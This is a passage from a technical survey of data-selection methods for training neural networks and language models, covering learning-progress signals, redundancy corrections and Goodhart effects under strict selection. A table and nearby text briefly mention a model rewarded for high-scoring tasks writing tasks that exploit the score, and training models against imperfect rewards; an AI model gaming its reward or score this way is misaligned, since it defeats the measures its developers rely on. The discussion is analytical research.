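Graves and colleagues want the fastest rate of improvement, so they divide progress by processing time, which they measure by the length of the longest input sequence in the batch. If training on a 50-word question with a one-word answer lowers the loss by 0.02, and training on a 1,000-word question lowers it by 0.10, the gains per word are 0.0004 and 0.0001. The selector therefore chooses the short question, although the long one lowers the loss five times as much. This is a sensible use of computing time if the questions are unrelated and any fall in loss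 is equally useful, but it is a mistake if the engineer wants a model that can handle long documents.

The bias should be weaker when the learner predicts every word, because a longer passage then offers a larger total gain. But a program that averages the loss over the words and then divides by length penalises length twice.

Excess loss can favour easy samples for a different reason. A small reference model has a high loss on samples that are too hard for it, so the gap between its loss and the learner's is small. In the earlier table of six questions, the multiplication 214 × 36 had the highest excess loss, 4.61 − 0.92 = 3.69. If a weaker reference model had a loss of 4.40 on it, the excess loss would be 0.21, and the question would drop from first place to fourth if the other scores stayed the same.

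Mindermann and colleagues used handwritten digits to measure how much such shortcuts change the ranking. They compared each version of their score with one that needed more computation but stayed close to the exact formula. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.63 when the reference model trained only on the holdout set. It fell to 0.51 when they also cut that model's parameters to a quarter. Some of the disagreement came from comparing learners that had trained on different samples.

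However, on three datasets of small images, a reference model with 21 times fewer parameters than the learner sped up training at least as much as one the same size as the learner, even though its accuracy was 7 to 11.5 per cent lower than the learner's. This is good evidence that small reference models do no harm in image classification. Reasoning problems may be different, because a small model may fail completely on problems that a large one can learn.

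Rare material can also look unlearnable. When a fifth of the classes supplied 80 per cent of the images, selecting by excess loss yielded somewhat fewer images from the rare classes than random sampling did, because the reference model had seen few of them. Mindermann and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the rare classes are also rare in the test set, but it is a bias for an engineer who needs the rare material.

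They also tried a selector that ignored the learner and took the samples with the lowest reference loss, which are the easiest for the reference model. It reached 48 per cent accuracy on photographs of clothing, compared with 70 for uniform sampling, and 60 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 87. Choosing the hardest samples can be just as bad, even without added label errors. On CINIC-10, another set of small images, high-loss selection reached 36 per cent and uniform sampling 80. Excess loss combines the two scores and did better than either.

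### Labels scrambled once

Blad and colleagues used a variant of their image experiment with no irreducible noise to test how difficulty affects the order of training. They kept the groups of one, two, three and four classes but drew each image's random label only once, before training. A picture of a cat might be labelled "dog" throughout, but a large enough network could memorise every label. The single-class group kept its true labels and was the easiest. In the four-class group, each label covered pictures of four different things, and the network essentially had to memorise them.

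On CIFAR-10, the selector that followed prediction error concentrated on the four-class group first, then the three-class, two-class and single-class groups. Gradient-momentum coupling, which compares a sample's gradient with recent gradients, produced nearly the reverse order. It began with the single-class and two-class groups and turned to the three-class group last. The three-class group started with a lower loss than the four-class group, but its loss fell more slowly under uniform sampling. The selector therefore favoured groups that improved quickly, which is not quite the same as going from easy to hard. Selecting by the absolute change in loss gave the same order as gradient-momentum coupling, but with large swings.

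The next table gives the area under the learner's loss curve, where uniform sampling scores 1.00 and lower is better.

| Signal | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Gradient-momentum coupling | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Absolute change in loss | 1.14 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-10, neither progress signal sped up learning, and the change in loss clearly slowed it, although all the methods ended at the same loss. Gradient-momentum coupling trained the groups in the same order but was almost as fast as uniform sampling, so the swings are a more likely cause of the delay than the order. On MNIST, gradient-momentum coupling beat uniform sampling, but there it focused on the three-class group first and gave the single-class group little training throughout. Prediction error did best on both datasets, which makes sense without noise, because a high loss then always means there is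 something left to learn. Blad and colleagues measured the loss on the scrambled labels themselves, so these results are about memorisation, not performance on new images.

Deferring a group is also less serious than neglecting it. When Blad and colleagues assigned the classes to groups at random, one group was easy at first and hard to master. Gradient-momentum coupling favoured it briefly, then again from about epoch 35, when the other groups had levelled off. A selector can return to a group only if it keeps sampling it in the meantime, and the training program ensured this by rewarding the selector for spreading its choices.

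*PAC* describes a similar sequence in a language model that was learning mathematics, coding and logic puzzles. In the first 50 steps after a uniform warm-up, the progress score was 0.31 for the puzzles and 0.03 for each of the other domains. The puzzles made up almost 60 per cent of the training for 150 steps, while mathematics and coding dropped from a third each to about a fifth. Once progress on the puzzles slowed, their share fell to about a quarter. The puzzles also scored highest at first on the selector's learnability term, so progress wasn't the only cause of their large early share.

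The researchers removed the learnability term to test the progress signal alone. Accuracy fell from 16.3 to 12.8 per cent on the AIME 2024 competition problems, and from 21.8 to 21.3 per cent on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench. They attribute this to slow progress on such problems, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The AIME drop amounts to about one problem out of 30, and is smaller than the standard deviation of 3.9 points between runs of the full method.

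### Scarce and abundant data

Starting with easy material is clearly right if the learner can't learn the hard material directly. Graves and colleagues gave a network 169 copying tasks. The hardest was to repeat a sequence of 13 items 13 times, and a network that trained only on that task never learned it.

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) presents a theory of which examples to keep when deleting part of a dataset before training. According to the theory, it is better to keep the easy examples if data is scarce and the hard ones if data is abundant. The theory concerns perceptrons, which classify points by which side of a flat boundary they lie on. A "teacher" perceptron labels the points, and a "student" perceptron tries to learn the teacher's boundary from those labels. Points far from the boundary are easy and points close to it are hard.

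A rough calculation shows why the answer can change. Suppose each point has 101 random coordinates with a variance of 1, and the student estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary by adding up all the points, after reversing those with negative labels. If n points lie at a distance m from the boundary, they contribute nm in the right direction, while their other 100 coordinates add up to a random error of about √(100n). With 50 easy points at a distance of 1.5, the useful part is 75 and the error about 71, so the estimate is off by 43 degrees. With 50 hard points at a distance of 0.2, the useful part is only 10 and the estimate is off by 82 degrees, hardly better than a random guess.

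Now suppose the student has seen so much data that it is only 5 degrees off. About 1 per cent of the points at 0.2 lie on the wrong side of its boundary, but practically none of the points at 1.5 do, so the points at 1.5 can't reveal the remaining error.

If this carries over to neural networks, a preference for easy samples should help on small datasets and do more harm in large-scale pretraining. But the theory covers deleting examples by a fixed measure of difficulty, not choosing them by learning progress. It also assumes that the teacher labels every point correctly, whereas many of the hardest examples on the web are wrong or random.

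Later work on language models also suggests favouring easy tasks only temporarily. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (Parashar, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found that easy tasks were important at the start of reinforcement learning but led to overfitting unless the schedule faded them out. A progress signal fades them out automatically when improvement stops, but not while the learner is still improving by memorising the answers. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) cites an experiment in which performance improved most on tasks of moderate difficulty.

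Uniform sampling may already provide some of the benefit of an easy-first order. Graves and colleagues suspect that the tasks a network is improving on fastest dominate its gradients, even when it trains equally on every task.

### Repairs and their side effects

Choosing some tasks at random is the usual protection against favouring easy ones, but it gives each task very little training when there are many tasks. Kanitscheider and colleagues gave about 90 per cent of the training to the fifth of tasks with the most progress, so the average task in that group got about 36 times as much training as the average task outside it. A larger random share would help the hard tasks, but much of it would go to tasks the agent had mastered or could never do.

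*PAC* instead makes the selector's estimate of each domain's value less certain as training goes on. After each step, the selector adds 0.02 to the variance of every estimate. It then draws a random value from each estimate and picks the domain with the highest draw, so a neglected domain soon gets another try. A domain from which the model can learn nothing more gets the same extra tries. The wasted training is tolerable with the three to nine domains in those experiments, but there would be much more of it with thousands of separate tasks.

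Another repair is to give progress more weight when the solve rate is low. Kanitscheider and colleagues did this because they wanted the agent to obtain as many items as possible at least 5 per cent of the time, and cared little about raising 95 per cent to nearly 100. A simple version could measure progress in the natural logarithm of the solve rate, so that a rise from 1 to 5 per cent counts as 1.61 and a rise from 50 to 90 per cent as 0.59. This gives the agent less training on making skills reliable, and makes the signal more sensitive to luck. If the agent's true solve rate is 1 per cent, 20 attempts include at least one success 18 per cent of the time, and the measured rate is then 5 per cent or more. The weighting also does not help with tasks that have no successes, which still score zero.

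Absolute progress, which counts declines as well as improvements, protects hard tasks that the agent has learned and is starting to forget. When Kanitscheider and colleagues counted only improvements, the agent went through cycles of learning and forgetting. If it got better at finding saplings, for example, the selector chose that task more often, so the agent spent more time on the surface and improved at finding other surface items. Meanwhile, it forgot how to obtain items from underground, and recovery took 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. Counting declines too stopped the cycles. The agent discovered 82 items with absolute progress and at most 79 when only improvements counted, in a single run of each, so the gain was mainly in stability. Absolute progress does not help with tasks that the agent has never learned. It also counts chance fluctuations as progress and rewards forgetting and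 relearning.

For tasks that the agent had never solved, changing the reward helped more than changing the selector. Under uniform sampling, the agent learned to obtain 17 items. With a small bonus for collecting any item on the list, whatever the current goal, it learned 43. When the bonus covered only items that the agent obtained less than 10 per cent of the time when asked, it learned about 70, and the progress-based selector raised that to 82. The bonus led the agent to its first successes on new items, and a selector cannot measure progress without them. The unrestricted bonus also favoured easy items, because the agent could earn it by collecting familiar items instead of looking for the one it had been asked to find.

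## When do progress signals favour redundant samples?

A noise-free sample that is hard enough to be worth learning can still waste training if another sample teaches the same thing. Within a batch, a selector that scores samples separately gives a copy the same score as the original, although the learner gains much less from the copy. Over longer stretches of training, a learner can keep improving on new variations of a skill it already has, and a progress signal counts each improvement, however little it is worth. Measuring progress more often fixes the problem with copies but not with variations, because the learner is still improving on them.

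### Copies in one batch

Suppose a learner has one parameter, θ, currently 0, and its loss on a sample is ½(θ − 1)². The gradient is −1, so a step with a learning rate of 0.5 moves θ to 0.5 and reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.125, a gain of 0.375. An exact copy of the sample also scores 0.375, because the selector scores each sample as if the learner trained on nothing else. But after the learner trains on the first sample, the gradient on the copy is only −0.5, so the next step moves θ to 0.75 and reduces the loss by only 0.094.

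The batch also contains an unrelated sample, which depends on a different parameter and would lower the loss by 0.25. The selector ranks it third, but it is the better second choice:

| Samples chosen | Sum of their scores | Actual fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 0.750 | 0.469 |
| One copy and the unrelated sample | 0.625 | 0.625 |

A selector that measured again after the first step would now value the copy at 0.094 and pick the unrelated sample. The mistake comes from using one measurement to choose several samples.

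The waste from duplicates also depends on the step size η. In this example, each copy lowers the loss by (1 − η)² times as much as the one before. That is a quarter as much when η is 0.5, but about 90 per cent as much when η is 0.05, so a single duplicate does little harm when steps are small. A batch full of duplicates is still wasteful, because at η = 0.05, 64 copies together lower the loss by only about 10 times as much as the first one does.

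*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) tested the effect of copies in active learning, where a program chooses which images people should label next. The dataset included every MNIST digit three times, with slight noise added so that the copies weren't identical. A selector called BALD scored each image individually by its expected information gain about the model's parameters, then took the ten with the highest scores. It did worse than choosing at random.

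Kirsch and colleagues then scored the batch as a whole, using a method called BatchBALD that counts overlapping information only once. For example, two questions that have the same yes-or-no answer can provide one bit of information each, but still only one bit together. BatchBALD still worked well on the tripled data. It also helped on ordinary MNIST, where images are similar but not copies. In batches of ten, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labelled images to reach 95 per cent accuracy, while BALD needed 250. The two methods are identical when the program picks one image at a time.

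Another remedy is to add randomness. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2021) describes selectors that draw images at random, with higher-scoring images more likely to be drawn, instead of always taking the highest-scoring ones. On a version of MNIST with four copies of each image, these selectors clearly beat taking the ten highest-scoring images and did about as well as BatchBALD with far less computation. OPUS samples candidates by score in a similar way.

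### Scoring the batch as a whole

For language models, *GREATS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) corrects each sample's score for the samples already in the batch. Like OPUS, it scores a sample by gradient alignment minus a penalty for overlap, but its penalty can also account for the curvature of the target loss. The selector picks the sample with the highest score, lowers the scores of samples that overlap with it, and repeats.

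In the example above, suppose the target loss is the sum of the two samples' losses, with the same curvature for both. Each copy then starts with a score of 0.50 and the unrelated sample with 0.33. After the selector picks one copy, the other copy's score drops to 0.25, so the selector picks the unrelated sample next, whose score is still 0.33. The scores are somewhat higher than the true gains because the formula ignores the curvature along a sample's own step, but the order is right. Wang, Wu and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in loss for batches in GPT-2 training and found that including the overlap term made the predictions considerably more accurate.

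GREATS needs a target set, but DivBS, the method in *Diversified Batch Selection for Training Acceleration* (Hong, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), uses the candidate batch itself. DivBS adds up the gradients of all the candidates and picks the sample whose gradient has the largest inner product with the total. It then removes that gradient's direction from the total and repeats. A copy of a chosen sample then scores zero, because nothing in its direction remains in the total.

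Hong and colleagues trained image classifiers on 10 per cent of each batch. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, selecting the samples with the highest loss gave 65.1 per cent accuracy and selecting those with the longest gradients gave 64.7, compared with 70.6 for uniform sampling and 73.1 for DivBS. On Tiny ImageNet, the two single-sample scores fell further behind, with about 37 per cent each, compared with 48.4 for uniform sampling and 50.8 for DivBS. Selecting for high loss or long gradients also favours mislabelled and very hard images, so redundancy probably explains only part of the poor results.

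*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces DivBS's weakness with noise to the total gradient. Each sample's gradient is part of the total it is compared with, so a very long gradient matches the total partly because it matches itself. An invented batch of four samples shows the effect. The first score is the inner product of a sample's gradient with the batch total, and the second leaves that sample out of the total.

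| Sample | Gradient | Score against whole batch | Score against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 0) | 18 | 9 |
| Copy of A | (3, 0, 0) | 18 | 9 |
| B, useful but unlike the rest | (0, 2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| C, wrong label | (0, 0, 5) | 25 | 0 |

DivBS picks C first, then A, then B, so it avoids the copy but starts with the mislabelled sample. Chen and colleagues' method, LOOM, uses the second kind of score and then corrects for overlap. This removes C, but B now looks just as worthless, and the copies raise each other's scores from 0 to 9. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that LOOM can neglect rare sources, and that data with duplicates needs either cleaning first or a score that leaves out all the near-copies together.

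The researchers fine-tuned language models on half of each batch of 128 samples. Average accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks was 54.2 per cent with the full batch, 53.9 with DivBS, 54.6 with GREATS and 56.5 with LOOM. Avoiding noise mattered more than avoiding redundancy. LOOM's average fell by 2.8 points when the researchers put each sample back into its own target, and by 0.6 when they ignored overlap. They also replaced 20 per cent of the responses with responses to other questions. Two older methods that match the whole batch's gradient picked these mismatched responses more often than chance, at 27.5 and 29.8 per cent of their selections, compared with 3.6 per cent for LOOM. UDS, which combines a usefulness score with a measure of variety in the samples' content, reached 56.0 per cent on the four tasks, so a diversity correction can beat the full batch without LOOM's change.

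### Redundancy in synthetic data

Overlap should matter more when a model writes the training data, since many samples may come from the same few sources, and a model rewarded for high-scoring tasks may copy one. Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, tested how well individual scores predict the value of a group of synthetic samples. They scored each sample by how much training on it lowered the loss on a small reference set, and built groups with nearly the same average score but very different mixtures of topics. When they trained a model on each whole group, the groups' effects on the reference loss differed far more than their average scores did.

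They continued training a model with 400 million parameters on groups of 5,120 samples. On three tests that require written answers, choosing groups by their measured effect raised average accuracy by 16.9 per cent relative to the starting model, compared with 6.3 per cent for choosing them by the average score of their individual samples and 4.7 per cent for choosing them at random. On multiple-choice tests the three methods did about equally well. Most of the advantage of measuring whole groups came from one test, SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage. With groups twice as large, the advantage on SQuAD disappeared, and the same calculation gives average gains of about 9 per cent for measured effect, 5 per cent for individual scores and 7 per cent for random choice.

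Jiao and Xiong also show that the error of the average score is limited by how much the gradients within a group differ. The average is exact when every sample is identical, but it doesn't capture how different samples cancel or complement each other. Checking how much the gradients vary therefore helps decide which groups to measure properly, and takes little computation. When they measured only the 20 per cent of groups with the most varied gradients, and scored the samples in the rest individually, they found 75 per cent of the best groups, compared with 20 per cent when they measured a random 20 per cent.

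In a second experiment, the researchers compared practical selectors on pools of rewritten web pages, with 1, 10 or 50 paraphrases of each page. Selecting by gradient alignment alone produced groups that lowered the reference loss a lot but were the least varied. Models trained on these groups did worse on written answers than models trained with GREATS or GMRel, a method that learns to account for relations between samples. In the pool with 50 paraphrases per page, GMRel overtook random selection when they tripled its weight on those relations. The right strength for a diversity correction therefore depends on how repetitive the pool is.

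### Learnable variations with little value

Corrections for overlap compare samples with one another, but they don't show whether a new sample is worth learning. A robot could keep improving at laying the same cutlery in slightly different positions. Each position is a new task with its own rising success rate, so a progress signal would keep favouring these tasks.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) was the first clear test of this problem. It used a simplified version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, with 15 useful tasks, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. It added 90 trivial repeats, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard tasks that the program always counted as failures. The progress signal was absolute learning progress in the success rate, with extra weight for tasks that the agent rarely completed, as in the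 earlier Minecraft experiments by Kanitscheider and colleagues.

The table gives medians over ten runs, and a task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20 per cent of the time.

| Selector | Success rate on useful tasks | Useful tasks learned (of 15) | Useful tasks and repeats learned (of 105) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0.10 | 3 | 4 |
| Progress only | 0.52 | 9 | 55 |
| Progress with a filter for dull tasks | 0.78 | 14 | 82 |

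Choosing tasks by learning progress worked much better than uniform sampling, mainly because it avoided the tasks that were too hard, but it didn't avoid the repeats. If all 105 learnable tasks improved equally fast, the repeats would get 86 per cent of the training because there were more of them. The same thing happens whenever a selector scores tasks separately. Dividing one skill into ten tasks can give that skill ten times as much training.

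Filtering out the 90 repeats also raised the number the agent learned from about 46 to about 68, even though it greatly reduced direct practice on them. An agent that has learned to collect wood well can probably collect five pieces without much separate training.

The filter was a language model, GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues told it which tasks the agent already did well, gave it examples of interesting choices and asked which of the remaining tasks people would find interesting. The selector then multiplied the weight of every task GPT-3 judged uninteresting by 0.001. Replacing GPT-3 with a hand-made rule that identified the uninteresting tasks gave almost the same results, so GPT-3's judgements were nearly as good as they could be in this test. The method also worked when the distractors were combinations of useful tasks or reworded versions of them ("gather wood" for "collect wood"). In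 BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 kinds of instruction, the agent learned 8 tasks with the filter, 4 with progress alone and 1 with uniform sampling.

A third experiment, in a simulated kitchen, is weaker evidence about redundancy. One agent learned 13 tasks proposed by GPT-4, while an agent that followed progress on randomly generated tasks learned 2. Most of the random tasks were too difficult, so the comparison mainly shows that GPT-4 proposed tasks of a more suitable difficulty.

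In Crafter, the researchers decided beforehand that the repeats were dull, but whether repeats are dull depends on the goal. When Pappalardo and colleagues wanted an agent to collect 64 pieces of wood in Craftax, practice with smaller amounts made the goal achievable. A filter that treated this practice as repetition would have removed steps the agent needed.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but object that humans and machines may not be able to learn from the same things, because they have different prior knowledge and learn in different ways. A language model has no special access to what it could still learn itself, and in fields that people haven't explored, it may be unable to distinguish a promising direction from a dead end. OMNI partly avoids this objection because it still measures the learner's own progress and uses the language model only to reject tasks.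 But a wrong rejection is hard to correct, since a task with a thousandth of its normal weight is hardly ever sampled. Zhang and colleagues themselves expect the language model's judgements to become less reliable if someone trains a task generator to satisfy them, and suggest updating the model with human feedback.

Common problem types cause a similar imbalance in reinforcement learning for language models. McKenzie and colleagues trained models on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of mathematics questions in which some types are far more frequent than others. When they selected individual questions by the variance of each question's rewards, a disproportionate share of training went to the common types. They then used the model's internal representations to arrange the questions in a tree of types and subtypes, and selected a branch before selecting a question. This gave rare types more training while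 keeping reward variance at a similar level.

The extra variety didn't improve every result. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the tree-based selector did well on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but did worse than some alternatives on several mathematics tests. Choosing by variety alone, ignoring rewards, wasn't the best method on any test. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that some of the added training went to skills that the tests barely measured. That is possible, but the results would look the same if the rare questions taught the model less.

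### Narrow selection and later training

Language models often go through several rounds of fine-tuning, for example on general instructions, then mathematics, then code. Data that looks redundant for the current round may preserve skills that a later round needs, and a selector that uses only current gains can't account for this. Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, prove a simple version of this by showing that two updates can improve the current task equally but leave the model differently prepared for the next one.

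Suppose one selector's data moves two parameters by (1, 0.5) and another's moves them by (1, −0.5). The current task depends only on the first parameter, so both selectors appear equally good. If the next task needs a higher second parameter, the first model starts closer to the solution, while the second has to reverse its 0.5 decrease. The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often.

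The paper also reports results for a sequence of five stages, with each selector choosing a quarter of the data. Selecting by gradient size or alignment scored 62.4 on the current stage, compared with 58.2 for random selection. But it caused more forgetting, with scores falling an average of 9.4 points from their earlier best, compared with 4.8 for random selection. The model also learned the next stage more slowly. Selecting by high loss gave similar results. Selecting for varied content scored 59.5 on the current stage, with an average drop of 4.3 points from earlier bests.

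These figures may not come from real training runs. The paper describes its model only as an "8B-class open LLM" and lists "candidate datasets", with alternatives for some stages, without stating which ones it used. It also refers to "LoRA-style adaptation dynamics" (LoRA trains a small set of added parameters) and to what "the intended implementation" does. The figures are therefore better treated as an illustration of the argument than as evidence for it. They also concern loss and gradients, not measured learning progress.

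Diversity corrections still have a limit, because a batch of mathematics questions can vary in topic, difficulty and wording and contain nothing that helps the model keep its ability to write code. Yang and colleagues therefore propose adding three terms to a sample's score: a bonus for covering skills that earlier selections neglected, a bonus for helping with a small set of problems that represent future needs, and a penalty for repeating the same skill or gradient direction. The second bonus requires guessing what the model will have to learn later. Yang and colleagues accept that narrow selection can be the right choice when nobody will train the model again, or when the next task closely resembles the current one.

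## What happens as selection on an imperfect signal gets stronger?

Learning progress and related signals are measurable proxies for a sample's true value, which is how much training on it would improve the learner on the target set. A flawed proxy does little harm if the selector only reweights a pool mildly. As selection gets stricter, the selected data can keep getting better, stop improving or get worse, depending on the kind of errors in the score.

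### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose a sample's score S is its true value V plus an error X, and that V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Half of the variance in scores comes from true value, so samples with score S have an average true value of S/2. The top 10 per cent of samples have a mean score of 2.48 and a mean true value of 1.24. For the top 1 per cent, the figures are 3.77 and 1.88. Stricter selection still finds better samples, but the average gap between score and true value also grows, from 1.24 to 1.88.

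With other variances, the average true value at a given score is

S × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

If the error has a variance of 4, the top 1 per cent have a mean score of 5.96 but a mean true value of 1.19. An engineer who compared two signals by the scores of the data they selected would therefore prefer the noisier one.

A related problem is best-of-many bias. If a selector compares 10 worthless sources whose scores are pure error with a variance of 1, the highest score averages 1.54. With 100 sources, it averages 2.51. A selector that chooses among thousands of single questions is therefore more exposed to this bias than one that chooses among a few domains. It also usually has fewer measurements of each question.

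The formula also provides a correction, which shrinks each score towards the average and shrinks noisier scores more. This changes the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others. A source with a score of 3 and an error variance of 4 has an expected true value of 0.6, while one with a score of 1.5 and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected true value of 1.2, so the selector should choose the second. Averaging four independent measurements of every sample also helps, raising the mean true value of the top 1 per cent from 1.88 to 2.38.

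### Rare large errors

Now suppose that one sample in every hundred is faulty, with a true value of zero and a higher score than any sample that isn't faulty. The other samples are as before.

| Share of samples kept | Mean true value, no faulty samples | Mean true value, 1 per cent faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 5% | 1.46 | 1.22 |
| 2% | 1.71 | 0.94 |
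| 1% | 1.88 | 0.00 |

The benefit of selecting data with this signal peaks when the selector keeps about 5 per cent of the data, and it disappears at 1 per cent. An engineer who tested the signal by keeping half the data would not see this problem.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. The paper is mainly about training language models against an imperfect reward, but it also analyses keeping only samples that score above a threshold, as many data selectors do. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has a much lighter tail, the mean true value of the selected samples falls back to the average of the whole pool as the threshold rises.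 This happens because a very high score then nearly always comes from an extreme error, which is unrelated to the sample's value. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, as with normal errors, mean true value keeps rising as long as there are better samples to find.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak failure, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. Independent errors can make selection useless, but they can't make the selected samples worse than average, because a sample with a higher true value is always at least as likely to pass the threshold. High-loss selection did far worse than uniform sampling on mislabelled images, so either the errors depended on the data or the selected samples were a poor combination.

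Errors can depend on the data without being biased or heavy-tailed. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is again normal with variance 1, and the error is zero for every sample with a true value below −1 or above 1. The samples in between have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Keeping the top 37 per cent gives a mean true value of about 0.74, but keeping the top 14 per cent gives 0.57 and the top 5 per cent 0.34. Mediocre samples with lucky errors outscore good samples that the program measured exactly. (The paper gives 0 as the limit under extreme selection. It is actually 1, because among the mediocre samples the better ones still pass more often, but it doesn't rise without limit as it would with independent errors.)

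Absolute learning progress resembles this example, because the sources with the most erratic measurements get many of the highest scores. The solve-rate score p(1 − p) can't have extreme errors, since it never exceeds 0.25, but a coin-flip question gets that maximum every time. Losses have no upper limit, so scores based on them may have heavier tails. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in the reward models they examined, but we can't infer from this how falls in loss are distributed. Graves and colleagues clipped their gains, which prevents a single extreme value from dominating but also treats all of the largest gains alike.

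### Goodhart's law

These failures are cases of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law, and each has a counterpart in data selection.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example in data selection |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses large errors | Random letters whose measured loss happens to fall |
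| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme scores | A high loss often means a hard sample, but a very high one may mean a wrong label |
| Causal | Acting on the score changes how it relates to the goal | Repeated training lowers the loss on a sample because the learner memorises it |
| Adversarial | Another agent influences the score for its own ends | A model rewarded for high-scoring tasks writes tasks that exploit the score |

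Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional form as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form to handle, because Bayesian shrinkage corrects for it. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, because the score can work well at every selection strength the engineer has tried and then fail abruptly at a higher one.

The causal form is a particular problem for progress signals. A quality score that depends only on a document's text stays the same however often the learner trains on it. But learning progress is a change that training produces, so selecting a sample for training can raise the score even if the learner gains nothing useful.

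Even without noise, a proxy can help at first and then do harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation that also applies to mixtures of data. Suppose three sources have scores of 3, 2 and −2 and true values of 0.8, 2.0 and 0.2, and that a mixture's value is the average of its sources' values, weighted by their shares. An equal mixture has a value of 1.00. The selector shifts the shares in the direction that raises the mean score fastest, mainly by taking training away from the third source. When that source's share reaches zero, the other two have 56 and 44 per cent, and the mixture's value is 1.33. After that, the selector can raise the score only by moving training from the second source to the first. Once all the training is on the first source, the value is 0.80, which is lower than that of the equal mixture.

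Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with proxy rewards at varying distances from the true one. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation got stronger. They also derived a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper limit on how far the proxy's direction could be from the true reward's. The rule prevented every decline but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. These experiments tested proxy rewards in general, not progress signals.

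### Limits of score-based pruning

The arithmetic so far adds up the values of separate samples, but selection can also distort the dataset as a whole. In score-based pruning, a program scores every sample once and keeps only the fraction with the best scores. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, show that as the pool grows, the remaining data look like the original data with regions cut out. A larger pool doesn't fill those gaps, because the program discards new samples from those regions too.

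In one of Ayed and Hayou's examples, the score is a stand-in for gradient size: the squared gap between a sample's label, 0 or 1, and the true probability that the label is 1. Where that probability is 0.9, most samples have label 1 and score 0.01, while the few with label 0 score 0.81. A strict selector keeps only the samples with label 0, so the model learns that the label there is always 0. When they kept 20 per cent of the data, the labels on the two sides of the boundary largely swapped.

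They prove that for two-class problems, if the score depends on the labels and the model is flexible enough, keeping less than a certain fraction of the data prevents the model from reaching the lowest possible error, even with unlimited data. A model trained on a random subset can still reach it. Another theorem covers almost any score and model, but shows only that the method fails on *some* distribution of data. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, selecting by gradient size, uncertainty or distance to the decision boundary generally did worse than random selection when keeping less than about 30 per cent of the images, though distance-based selection came close to random in one setting.

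The theorems would also apply to a progress score computed once and then frozen, provided it varies smoothly and has no large groups of ties. They don't cover a selector that keeps measuring progress, because the regions it leaves out change during training.

Ayed and Hayou repair the selector by choosing part of the data at random from the rejected samples and giving these samples more weight in the loss. If the selector keeps 20 per cent of a pool and chooses a tenth of that at random, each random sample counts about 41 times as much as a high-scoring one. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on the full data. In their two-class example, the repaired selector needed a third to a half as much data as random selection when selection was moderately strong, but random selection still did better when they kept only 10 per cent. Progress-based selectors that draw some tasks uniformly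 don't usually add such weights, so the uniform draws reduce the distortion without removing it.

### Experiments that vary the fraction kept

Most experiments that vary selection strength on language models use fixed quality scores. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021), an early example, trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on web pages chosen by a classifier. Every model got 40 gigabytes of text, so stricter filtering didn't mean less data. As the filter discarded more pages, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first, then fell. The strictest filter, which discarded 93 per cent of pages, was best on almost none of the tasks.

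Stricter selection can improve a model's results on one test and worsen them on another. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models with 350 million parameters on the web pages that a classifier rated most similar to a trusted collection, with enough data to avoid repetition at every level of selection. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as they kept a smaller fraction of the pages. But for most of the trusted collections they tried, the model's loss on the collection fell and then rose. With two collections, the strictest selection left the model worse at predicting the trusted text than a model trained on unfiltered pages. The classifier gives high scores to pages that are unlike ordinary web text, so strict selection leaves out pages similar to the more ordinary parts of the trusted collection.

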